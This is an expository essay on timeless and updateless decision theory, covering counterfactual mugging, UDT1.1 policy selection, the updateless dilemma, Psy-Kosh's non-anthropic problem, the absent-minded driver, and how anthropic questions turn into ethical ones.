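EDT and TDT disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion gives some people both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to abstain, since abstaining will not remove the lesion. But choosing to smoke is evidence of having the lesion, so EDT, at least as Yudkowsky reads it, recommends abstaining. In TDT's diagram, the agent's output does not affect the lesion, so the agent treats the lesion as fixed whichever act it considers, and smokes. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky says the theory's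 main attraction is that it agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem and with CDT about problems like the lesion. He also claims that it leads to mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

CDT and EDT both fail in a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is an excellent judge of character finds you stranded in the desert. He will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him when you get there. Once you are in town, paying costs money and can't affect a rescue that has already happened, so CDT and EDT both advise against it. The driver foresees this and leaves anyone who follows either theory in the desert. Under TDT, the driver's judgement and the rescue both depend on your computation. When you consider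 refusing, step 3 has you recalculate both, and you find that someone who refuses would not have got to town. You therefore pay, and the driver picks you up because he expects you to.

Yudkowsky thought TDT solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also made a stronger claim, that a TDT agent would not choose to rewrite itself, but only for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. A commenter soon found a game outside that limit. You submit a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in a pool with two TDT programs that have read yours. No program knows which of the others it will face. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual betrayal pays 1 each, and a lone betrayer gets 6 while the victim gets 0. If you submit a CDT program, each TDT program has a 50% chance of facing its twin. Cooperating is worth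 2.5 to it on average (5 against the twin, 0 against yours), while betraying is worth 1, because the twin would betray too. It therefore cooperates, and your program betrays it and gets 6, whereas a TDT program in your program's place would have got 5.

So even a TDT agent would submit a CDT program. Yudkowsky granted that this was an interesting dilemma, and wondered whether the two TDT programs might do better to betray anyone who entered a CDT program, as a deterrent. One of the open problems he listed was which side gets to commit first in such a contest.

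### Counterfactual mugging

Several months earlier, in March 2009, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, had posted another problem, *Counterfactual Mugging*. A being called Omega, which never lies and predicts people extremely well, appears and tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You had no warning, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand, and Omega will never return. Nesov also supposed that the coin lands the same way in nearly every quantum branch of the universe, so no large group of your other selves collects the $10,000.

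Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100. A commenter later noticed that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a version of the problem from someone named Korff in 2007.

A TDT agent pays the driver in the desert but refuses to pay Omega. Step 3 recalculated the rescue because it depended on the agent's computation, but the coin toss doesn't depend on anything the agent does. Having seen tails, the agent fills in tails at step 2, and this stays fixed whether it sets its output to "pay" or "refuse". Its output still determines what Omega would have done after heads, but the agent now gives heads zero probability, so it counts only the $100 it would lose by paying.

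CDT and EDT also recommend refusing once the coin has landed, according to LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*. A causal theorist would commit to paying only if asked before Omega had examined her, because only then would the prediction be an effect of her commitment. An evidential theorist would commit at any time until she learned the result of the toss. Economists call this pattern dynamic inconsistency, because the agent would commit in advance not to do what it will later think best.

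In defence of paying, one commenter argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, then when Y turns up, "you'd better bloody well do X". Another described a man whose neighbour spends $100 on his behalf for one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw. The ticket loses and the neighbour wants his money back. Some readers thought the man clearly owed it, but others pointed out that he has to go on living next to this neighbour, and that the prize never depended on his willingness to repay. The first argument shows that a disposition to pay is worth having before the toss, but not that acting on it is rational for someone who already knows that paying will cost her $100 and bring her nothing. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem don't face this difficulty, because when they choose, they still expect to find the million.

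A different objection involves a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With the amounts in Nesov's problem, paying is the better policy only if No-mega accounts for less than about 33% of the encounters, so refusing is better if the two beings are equally likely to appear. Defenders of paying accepted the arithmetic but thought it mattered little, since someone standing in front of Omega has excellent evidence for Omega and none for No-mega. This reply is reasonable, but it lets the agent use some of its observations (that Omega exists and makes such offers) while ignoring another (that the coin landed tails), so its defenders need to explain which observations the agent should use.

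Nesov drew it by imagining a state of knowledge that includes the description of the problem but not the result of the toss, though the agent is never in that state. Yudkowsky shared the intuition and wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, but in the summer of 2009 he had no good formal way to do so.

The same entry notes that CDT and EDT agents can also reach the updateless answer, which is to pay, if they take seriously the possibility that they are in a simulation. This is a self-locating belief. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, the person who hears the request might be the simulation, in which case the coin really landed heads and agreeing will earn the $10,000. The argument works only if Omega predicts you with a simulation detailed enough for you to wonder whether you are it, rather than by some cruder method.

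### Dai's algorithm

Dai asked his readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and an input X, a bit string representing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y. "Run S" is not a helpful answer to how it should choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

Suppose S returns the string Y rather than Z on input X. Any program that calls S with input X then receives Y, which affects the rest of that program's run. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has wider logical consequences. Another program might contain a subroutine whose code differs from S but which always returns the same output, or the first bit of that output, so the choice of Y also determines what that subroutine returns. Dai then treated the physical universe as another program, in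 which S is running somewhere, perhaps in many places.

The programmer builds four things into the agent. The first is a list of world-programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, one for each way the universe might be. Each world-program has a set of possible execution histories, written E1 for P1, E2 for P2 and so on, where a history is a complete record of what happens when the program runs. There is also a utility function U, which gives a number to every combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. Finally there is a subroutine that Dai called "mathematical intuition". For each possible output Y it supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of histories, which represents how the worlds would probably run if S returned Y on input X. The agent then returns the output with the highest value of

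EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all the combinations. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), a short note that tidies up the notation, writes the mathematical intuition as a function M(X, Y, E), whose values must add up to 1 for each choice of X and Y.

The agent never uses X to revise the probabilities of the worlds. It uses the input to identify which calls to S it is deciding about, then looks for those calls, and anything that depends on them, in every world on its list. If its preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, Dai said, the utility function breaks down into a probability for each world-program and a separate utility for each history. This bears on Jacques Mallah's 2001 complaint that Dai's earlier procedure still needed a weight for each kind of world. The procedure does need these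 weights, and in the 2009 version the designer supplies them as part of the agent's preferences.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which he wrote as a few lines of code in the programming language Python. The AI starts with $100. On one side of the coin, the world-program calls S and takes away $100 if S returns "give $100". On the other side it never asks S for money. It runs a subroutine called Omega_Predict, which works out what S would have returned if asked, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". With an accurate predictor, and with utility equal to the final balance, the results are:

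| Output of S when asked | Balance if the coin lands on the asking side | Balance if it lands on the other side | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays, and the difference of $4,950 is the same as Nesov's figure for someone judging the deal before the toss. An agent using TDT has already discarded the third column by the time it chooses, so it compares paying $0 with paying $100 and refuses. UDT recommends paying even if Omega is a weak predictor. Refusing saves $100 if the coin lands one way, and paying gives a better chance of $10,000 if it lands the other way, so paying has the higher expected value whenever Omega is more than one percentage point likelier to predict "give" for a payer than for a refuser.

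Dai's second example addresses the concern that an agent that never updates cannot learn anything. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time in view of the AI. Before each draw, the AI assigns a probability *q* to the next ball being red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white, so confident mistakes are heavily penalized. The world-program can run with any of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten balls, and the AI aims to maximize its average score over all of them.

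If the first two balls are red, S receives the input "red, red" and must choose *q*. S receives that input only in orders that begin with two reds, so its choice affects the score only in those orders. Three-eighths of them have a red ball third. With weights of 3/8 and 5/8, the average of log₂ *q* and log₂(1 − *q*) is highest when *q* is 3/8, so the AI outputs 3/8. A Bayesian who had updated on the first two draws would give the same probability, since three of the eight remaining balls are red. In Dai's sample run, the AI's forecasts follow this rule throughout, starting at 0.5 and falling to 0 once the last red ball has been drawn.

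UDT behaves like ordinary updating as long as the agent's response to an observation matters only in worlds where it makes that observation. The other worlds then add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero. This condition fails in the mugging because, in the world where the $10,000 is paid out, nobody asks S for money, but a predictor's result depends on what S would do if asked. A world with more copies of the agent also contains more calls to S, so an agent that adds up its copies' winnings will often bet as if it had accepted SIA.

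After reading the summary, Dai noticed another difference between his approach and Yudkowsky's theory. TDT is causal in style, since it cuts into a causal diagram and sets a node. Dai described his own approach as evidential, in which one assumes that S is equivalent to a particular procedure, works out what else would then be true, and evaluates the result. He thought this was simpler and asked what advantage the causal version had. One answer was that a diagram shows the direction of influence, which lets TDT handle the smoking lesion case correctly. Functional decision theory, a later relative of both, kept the causal diagrams.

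### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a mistake in his theory. He had described UDT as if the agent looked for the best overall plan and then carried out its part. But the algorithm he had written down looks for the best output for the one input it receives, and he had assumed that this would automatically produce the best plan.

In his counterexample, Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The copy with number 1 runs the original algorithm and considers what follows if S returns A on input 1. If this implies that S returns A on input 2, then by symmetry returning B on input 1 implies B on input 2, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that S returns B on input 2, then by symmetry returning B on input 1 implies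 A on input 2, and both options are worth $10, so the copy may as well pick A. But the copy with number 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

Several readers replied that the answer was obvious: the person with number 1 should take A and the person with number 2 should take B. Dai agreed that people could find it. He wanted to know what in the algorithm would lead an AI to find it, in this problem and in every other problem of the same kind. His correction, called UDT1.1, has the agent put its input aside and compare complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

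| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings are equally good. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If the program picks the third row, the copy with number 1 looks up its own input and returns A, and the other returns B. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition becomes M(f, E), the probability of the histories E if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). It needs to do the large calculation only once, since it can look up every later decision in f*.

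The first version can fail even without ties. In a case from the LessWrong entry, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and he pays nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent starts out fairly sure that its counterpart will take $10, the first version can lead it to take $10 too, and the counterpart may do so for the same reason. Neither can gain by switching alone. An agent using UDT1.1 compares the two mappings in which the choices match, so it always takes the $20.

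Choosing policies in this way also affects how an agent should act in ordinary conflicts. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Standard game theory says carrying out the threat is irrational, since revenge now would take effort and gain her nothing. Under UDT she should carry it out if people like Bob seldom steal from people like her, because she then rarely has to take revenge and is better off overall. A reader may find this less appealing than paying the driver in the desert. It also depends on Bob being able to tell in advance what sort of person Alice is. If thieves can't tell, the policy only gets her into fights.

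UDT1.1 is also impractical to compute. An agent with two possible outputs and inputs of only 20 bits has 2^1,048,576 mappings to compare, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Dai had said from the start that he described a brute-force search to keep the explanation simple, and that a real system would need something cleverer. In 2010 he worried more that the correction works only when all the agents share the same source code and the same preferences. When they don't, no single mapping is best for everyone, and the agents have to agree on one. He suspected that reasoning about logical connections between agents would never be enough to produce a fair bargain, since it had already failed to coordinate two copies of one agent.

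### Logical uncertainty and human preferences

Dai pointed out in the original post that the algorithm leaves two parts unspecified. The larger is the mathematical intuition, a placeholder for a solution that nobody had.

Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees all the logical consequences of what she knows, so she gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every mathematical falsehood a probability of 0. But what a particular program S returns on input X is a mathematical fact, so "S returns Y" is false for every possible output Y except one, just as "123 × 456 = 56,087" is false. The agent still has to work out what would happen in the universe if each of these statements were true. Dai was not sure that maximising expected utility was the right way to deal with this kind of uncertainty, and he offered his formula as a placeholder until someone found out.

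He pressed Yudkowsky on the same point. Nobody knew how to assign a probability to a famous unproved conjecture, or whether doing so made sense. Nor could anyone measure how closely two agents' decisions are connected, except in easy cases where the agents are identical or provably equivalent. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal theory either. He had attached a few simple logical inferences to causal diagrams. He thought that people reason about such connections all the time, with apparently good results, but he admitted that this was no substitute for knowing how.

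The gap affects what the agent does. Dai imagined two similar but not identical agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, the second seeing the first one's move. Since UDT ignores the observation, the second agent can still regard the two decisions as connected and cooperate. But suppose the second agent has a much faster computer, and its mathematical intuition simulates the first agent exactly. It then knows for certain what the first agent does, so it no longer regards the decisions as connected, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too, so both do worse because one of them is better at mathematics. Dai saw no remedy within his theory, because the agent chooses only its output, not how its mathematical intuition works. Nesov doubted that exact simulation was a sensible way to reason about another agent and asked why the second player would provoke mutual defection.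 Dai answered that the algorithm, as he had written it, gives the second player no choice.

In September 2009, Nesov raised a version of counterfactual mugging with the same difficulty. Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi in place of the coin and asks for $100 if the digit is 0. Before anyone calculates the digit, both values seem equally likely, and a policy of paying looks as good as it did with the coin. Once the agent calculates the digit and gets 0, the history in which it was 1 is logically impossible, whereas the coin could have landed the other way. If the agent should still pay, it has to ignore a correct calculation, and someone has to decide how much arithmetic it may do before its policy is fixed. UDT as Dai wrote it does not settle this. The LessWrong entry says that logical uncertainty has not yet been properly formalised and that much of the research on UDT concerns it.

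The utility function is the other part Dai left blank. People care about other people, and Dai's agent serves their interests only if someone translates what they care about into preferences over how world-programs execute, without distorting it. He called this the second major open problem. One commenter on his post explained that it is hard because people can use the preferences somewhere in the structure of their minds but can't state them in full, while computers, which can carry out enormous calculations, need a full statement before they can start.

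Dai's third example requires both blanks to be filled in their most general form. The everything-list had formed around Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. Dai suggested making this hypothesis the default setting for a decision theory, because no one can rule it out. An agent in that setting would try to improve all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its own output. Before it could choose anything, someone would have to specify in a formal language what humans want from every mathematical structure.

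## The 2009 dispute over updating on one's own existence

Yudkowsky admired Dai's theory, but one of its consequences alarmed him. In an August 2009 comment on Dai's post, he wrote that taking the algorithm at face value meant either accepting SIA or rejecting anthropic reasoning altogether.

His example used a coin and coloured rooms. If the coin lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies (a number with more digits than the visible universe has atoms) wake in green ones. If you wake and see red, SSA with all the copies in the reference class makes you all but certain of tails, because on heads you would almost surely have seen green. An agent using UDT bets as if heads and tails were still equally likely, because its program receives the input "red room" exactly once in each world. SIA also gives 50%, since the extra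 copies first raise the weight of heads enormously and seeing a red room then lowers it by the same factor. An observer could therefore describe the agent either as following SIA or as never drawing conclusions from where it finds itself. Yudkowsky said he did not yet know how to interpret the algorithm's behaviour as a set of beliefs.

He had been discussing a narrower difficulty with Bostrom, about timeless agents who care what happens to their copies. In September 2009 he developed it into a separate problem, which became known as the updateless dilemma.

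### The updateless dilemma

The coin is the 256th binary digit of pi, which you have never looked up. Twenty copies of you wake up. If the digit is 1 (heads), eighteen are in green rooms and two in red. If it is 0 (tails), two are in green rooms and eighteen in red. The copies care about one another's money as much as their own. Someone who knows the digit then offers all the copies in green rooms a deal that would give each green-room copy $1 and take $3 from each red-room copy. The deal goes ahead only if every copy asked says yes.

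| | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | Total if they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 gain $1 each | 2 lose $3 each | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 gain $1 each | 18 lose $3 each | −$52 |

Before the experiment, accepting is worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so you want your copies to refuse. Then you wake in a green room. Eighteen of the twenty copies see green if the coin lands heads, but only two do if it lands tails, so you raise the probability of heads to 90%. Accepting is now worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60. Every copy in a green room reasons this way, so they all accept the deal you wanted them to refuse. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that could foresee this would rewrite itself so that its later copies did not update on such evidence.

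Changing from SSA to SIA does not help. Both worlds contain twenty copies, so the two principles agree on 90%.

Yudkowsky first suspected that adding up benefits to a varying number of copies caused the problem. He therefore gave a second version, in which the agent cares only about how many paperclips exist. If the copies in green rooms accept, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of accepting is −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 after the agent sees green, so the conflict remains even though nobody's welfare is at stake.

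Bostrom suggested in conversation that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility. On heads, a copy in a green room is one of eighteen who bring about the gain, and on tails it is one of two who bring about the loss. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so the copy refuses. Sharing responsibility exactly cancels the update, because 0.9/18 and 0.1/2 both equal 0.05, which restores the even odds. Yudkowsky initially found the suggestion distasteful. The rule gives the right answer, but it needs a separate justification because a copy that refuses stops the whole deal, not an eighteenth of it.

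One reader changed the rules so that each copy in a green room decides on a separate deal for the whole group. Heads then produces eighteen deals that gain $12 each, and tails produces two that lose $52 each. Before the copies wake, accepting every deal has an expected value of 0.5 × $216 − 0.5 × $104 = $56, and they are right to say yes both then and after waking. A 90% credence in heads is therefore a good guide when every copy's answer has its own payoff, but it leads to the wrong decision when eighteen answers together produce one payoff and each copy treats that payoff as the result of her own answer.

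Yudkowsky found arguments from this kind of inconsistency persuasive, but he was reluctant to give up anthropic reasoning because of Boltzmann brains. These are observers who form by chance out of disordered matter, with false memories, and who vastly outnumber ordinary observers on some cosmological theories. Seeing an orderly world is ordinarily evidence against being a Boltzmann brain, but an agent that may not update on its own situation seems unable to use that evidence. Dai replied that an agent using UDT would never conclude that it was or wasn't a Boltzmann brain, because it regards itself as running both in ordinary places and as a Boltzmann brain. It would care mainly about the ordinary places, since a Boltzmann brain falls apart before its choices can do any good. Yudkowsky's colleague Marcello had responded differently, saying that they didn't want to build conscious AIs and so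 didn't want AIs that used anthropic reasoning. Yudkowsky answered that if the reasoning is too confused to put in a machine, perhaps people should not use it either.

### Psy-Kosh's version without copies

A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh pointed out that the dilemma does not need copies. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty different people agree on a strategy in advance. One bucket holds eighteen green marbles and two red, another holds two green and eighteen red, and the unknown digit determines which bucket they use. Each person draws a marble and looks at it privately, and everyone with a green marble is offered the same deal as before. The group wants its members to refuse, yet anyone holding a green marble should be 90% confident that it came from the mostly green bucket, so accepting again looks worthwhile.

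Everyone in this version knows who and where she is. She has drawn a marble from a bucket, a textbook case for Bayesian updating. Psy-Kosh argued that if Yudkowsky's dilemma is a reason not to update on anthropic evidence, it is equally a reason not to update on a marble. Yudkowsky added a note to his post acknowledging Psy-Kosh's version. Psy-Kosh himself kept the 90% probability. He thought the odd payment rule might require someone to choose as if she had not updated, but that this was no reason to change her belief.

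*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong post of December 2010, replaced the marbles with a simpler game. Ten people care about the same charity. Someone puts them in separate rooms and tosses a coin. Heads makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider", and tails makes nine of them deciders. Each person learns only her own status. The deciders then say "yea" or "nay":

- If they all say "nay", the charity gets $700 however the coin landed.
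- If they all say "yea", it gets $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads.
- If they disagree, it gets nothing.

In advance, "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should agree on "nay" and its certain $700. But someone who learns that she is a decider should be 90% sure of tails, and "yea" then seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. The post's challenge to readers was to find the error in the second calculation without appealing to UDT.

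Some readers divided the responsibility among the deciders, as Bostrom had. Dividing each donation by the number of deciders makes "yea" worth $110 and "nay" worth $140. Others thought the decision-maker was the group of deciders as a whole, which always exists and always hears that it is deciding, and so learns nothing about the coin. Another reader compared the problem to agreeing to meet a friend at a pizzeria. If you notice a better restaurant two blocks away, you should still go to the pizzeria, because arriving at the same place matters more than acting on what only you know.

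The most useful answer was to count the cases in which a given person, say Alice, is not a decider. In those cases tails has a 10% probability, and if the deciders all say "yea", the charity gets an average of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Alice is a decider half the time, so the overall average is $550, halfway between $910 and $190. The $910 is the correct average for the cases in which Alice is a decider, but it is the wrong number for judging a policy, because the argument that leads her to say "yea" in those cases also leads the other nine to say it when they are deciders and she isn't.

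This explains why the group should plan to say "nay", but it does not by itself tell Alice what to do. Once she knows she is a decider, she knows she is not in one of the $190 occasions, much as someone who has seen Omega's coin land tails knows she is not in the world where she collects $10,000. A more conventional way out is for her to treat the other deciders' answers as fixed. If she expects them to keep to the agreed "nay", then "yea" is worth only $10 to the charity, so she keeps to the agreement. If she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. Both patterns are stable, and the group's earlier discussion lets its members choose the better one. The conflict is sharpest for someone who updates to 90% and also believes that the others will answer exactly as she does, because she then compares $910 for "yea" with $700 for "nay".

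Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, argued that Yudkowsky's dilemma and Psy-Kosh's problem are the same problem and that both belong to standard probability theory. He also argued that such paradoxes are common, and that people attribute them to anthropics when copies are involved. The essay begins from the rule that one's average credence after an observation must equal one's credence before it. Alice's 90% satisfies this rule because she sees green half the time, and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% is 50%. The group would also be right to stay at 50% on learning that somebody drew green, because somebody always does. Both probabilities are therefore correct, given different information. This clarifies the problem, but Alice has both pieces of information when she has to answer, and probability theory alone does not determine which she should act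 on.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists had been arguing about a similar conflict since 1997, when Piccione and Rubinstein published the paper that Elga cites as a source of Sleeping Beauty. Dai brought their example to LessWrong in the post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which has the same title as a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein by three other game theorists. A driver reaches intersection X and, if he stays on the road, intersection Y. Leaving at X is worth 0, leaving at Y is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

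Suppose first that he must do the same thing at both intersections. Leaving gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1, so he sets out planning to continue. When he reaches an intersection, though, he thinks it equally likely to be X or Y, since his plan takes him through both. Leaving now seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. If he acts on this, he leaves at X and gets 0.

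He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his expected payoff at the start is

*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Now let α be the probability he gives to being at X when he comes to an intersection. His expected payoff becomes

α[*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)] + (1 − α)[*p* + 4(1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 2/3, he reaches Y on two trips out of three, so he makes two visits to Y for every three to X, and α is 0.6. If he keeps α at 0.6, the best *p* is 1/3. He therefore wants to change his plan even though he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn.

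One flaw in this is that α depends on *p*. A commenter put α = 1/(1 + *p*) into the formula and got (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about *p* = 0.53, still not 2/3. The commenter explained that this quantity, an average over visits to intersections, double-counts any trip that reaches both, because such a trip contains two decisions but only one payoff. The $910 calculation in Psy-Kosh's problem makes a similar error, because tails produces nine deciders but only one donation.

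In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the paper Dai was discussing, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that the driver's considerations differ at the start and on the road but deny that any paradox follows. In their analysis, he chooses only for the intersection in front of him and treats his behaviour at the other as fixed. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he continues here, he expects 2 if this is X and 1 if it is Y, which averages 1.6 when α, the probability that this is X, is 0.6. If he leaves, he expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, which is also 1.6, so he gains nothing by departing from his plan.

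Dai thought this was a needlessly complicated way of defending the plan. Several choices can pass the test, though only one of them is best at the start. When the driver has no way to randomise, none passes. If he plans to continue, leaving looks better, and if he plans to leave, he must be at X, where continuing once and leaving at Y would get him 4. The driver could instead work out the best plan again at each intersection and follow it. Under UDT, he does this by finding the rule with the highest average payoff at the end of the trip. That rule is to leave for one-third of the random numbers he might draw.

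Dai did not want to call the professionals crazy for missing this (Aumann had won a Nobel Prize for his work in game theory). He guessed that the answer might have been too simple to publish or too alien for people to follow, and that the three were not thinking about an AI that could choose its own decision theory. He also suspected that people feel the probability of being at X ought to matter. In the comments he admitted that UDT works without computing that probability, which left him unsatisfied with it as an account of belief.

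Philosophers have continued to disagree about that probability. Schwarz, in *The Absentminded Driver* (2008), traced the paradox to the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty. On the road, a halfer gives each complete trip the same probability as he did at the start, so he expects the same payoff and has no reason to change his mind. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz later combined the halfer and thirder answers each with causal and evidential decision theory and got four different solutions. Rabinowicz, in *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), largely sided with Aumann and his co-authors and thought the driver only appeared to be in danger of abandoning his plan. A later commenter on Dai's post denied that "I am at X and not at Y" describes an event, because on some trips the driver is at both.

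Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend 0.53. They argue that when the driver sees an intersection, he learns that he has not already left the road. They prove that if he updates in any other way, someone can sell him one bet before the trip and another at each intersection that together guarantee a loss. Their proof supports his credence more than his choice of *p*, because the bets on the road pay once per intersection and the drive pays once per trip. They also accept the awkward result that it would not be rational for the driver to bind himself in advance to either 2/3 or 0.53, since he would regret 2/3 once on the road, and 0.53 is a mistake from where he starts.

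### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-writer on Overcoming Bias, thought it was a mistake to blame anthropic updating. Game theorists have standard ways of handling the many cases in which people will later want to depart from the plan they now think best. Until someone had tried those methods on Yudkowsky's dilemma and failed, Hanson wrote, it was a huge leap to conclude that anthropic updating was at fault.

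Dai answered that he and the others were blaming Bayesian updating in general, not just anthropic updating. They were proposing a decision theory that does without it, and anthropic problems were only one application. He claimed that UDT seemed to deal with every inconsistency over time involving a single agent, and listed Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver. Problems with several agents remained open because there was no theory of logical uncertainty. Hanson found this a strange claim of success, because the ordinary cases in game theory all involve several agents and Dai seemed to be saying that he had solved the problem except in those cases.

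They then worked through a case much like Alice's threat to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Player A can cheat player B, and B can then punish A, though doing so also hurts B. As with Alice, UDT favours punishing if A can predict B, because A is less likely to cheat someone who would punish him. But A can reason the same way and may resolve to cheat whatever he predicts about B, expecting B to foresee this and give up on punishment as pointless. Dai conceded that UDT removes the inconsistency but allows more possible outcomes, because it in effect treats sequential moves as simultaneous.

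Another commenter restated this point in standard game theory terms. "Never cheat, always punish" and "always cheat, never punish" are both equilibria of the game, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Game theorists usually discard the first by reasoning backwards from the last move, where B has no motive to punish. An agent that never updates can't use that argument, and Dai had no replacement for it.

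Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the claim to have solved inconsistency over time in general, but weaker against Dai's diagnosis. Psy-Kosh's problem gives all ten people the same goal, so they have no conflict of interest for game theory to manage. The standard remedy there, holding the others' answers fixed, works only after they have agreed on a plan and trust one another to follow it.

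### Turning anthropic questions into ethical ones

By early September 2009 Dai had applied UDT to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who tells physicists not to run an experiment to decide between two theories because the second predicts a trillion times as many observers. Dai made this a decision problem by adding consequences. Running the experiment costs one dollar. Skipping it and assuming the second theory is true saves the dollar, but if the first theory is true, a power plant later designed using the wrong physics explodes and kills someone.

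An agent using UDT gives each theory a probability of 1/2 and never updates on its own existence. The number of people still affects its decision, because its program runs about a trillion times as often in worlds where the second theory holds. A policy of skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each in the larger world for every person it kills in the smaller one. Dai compared this to Yudkowsky's earlier question of whether it is better for one person to be tortured or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a dust speck in the eye. Someone who adds up small benefits across people without limit will skip the experiment and behave like the Presumptuous Philosopher, while someone who thinks that no number of dollars makes up for a death will run it.

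Dai's general conclusion was that UDT converts problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems. He saw three ways to respond. People with firmer views about belief than about ethics could adjust their ethics to match, and people with firmer views about ethics could adjust their beliefs. Or they could decide that the two subjects should not be so closely linked and that the whole approach was a mistake. Dai had wavered between the first two. He had taken the first when he argued for giving individuals less moral weight if it takes a longer program to specify them, and the second when he suggested that the choice of prior probabilities might be more or less arbitrary.

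A reader showed how much depends on the ethics by imagining an endless list of theories, in which the *n*th has a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ and contains a trillion to the power *n* observers. Under SIA, each theory is half a trillion times as probable as the one before, so the weights have no finite total and can't be turned into probabilities. Another reader said this gave some support to an idea he had distrusted, which was to scale down the value of what happens to people by the total number of people in their universe. That idea changes values to avoid a problem with probability. Armstrong later made this dependence on values the basis of his own theory.

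Others doubted that anything had been explained. One commenter said he did not care about mathematically possible worlds other than the real one. He would pay for the experiment, and he took this to mean that he rejected SIA. Dai replied with counterfactual mugging, arguing that anyone who expects to meet Omega should want his future self to care about the world in which the coin landed the other way, because this makes him better off now. This argument applies only to someone who has not yet seen the coin. Another commenter thought UDT corrected some mistakes in the usual decision theories but left every remaining question to depend on preferences that nobody had specified.

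### Whether beliefs need decisions

Preferences over worlds may be enough for an agent that only has to choose, but a person about to go through one of these experiments also wants to know what she will see. Yudkowsky made this point later in September 2009 with a puzzle he called the anthropic trilemma. Suppose you are a computer program and you buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You arrange for the computer to pause you before the draw and, if you win, to make a trillion copies of you, wake them for ten seconds so that they see the result, and then merge them back into one. If what you should expect depends on the number of copies, you should expect to see that you have won, at odds of about a thousand to one.

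Yudkowsky saw three main options and disliked all of them:

- You can accept that people could make themselves experience winning lotteries by copying themselves.
- You can expect to see a win and also expect, a few seconds later, to find that you have lost, which breaks the ordinary rules connecting probabilities at different times.
- You can deny that there is any fact about which future person you will be, in which case you have no more reason to expect to wake up as yourself than as a stranger.

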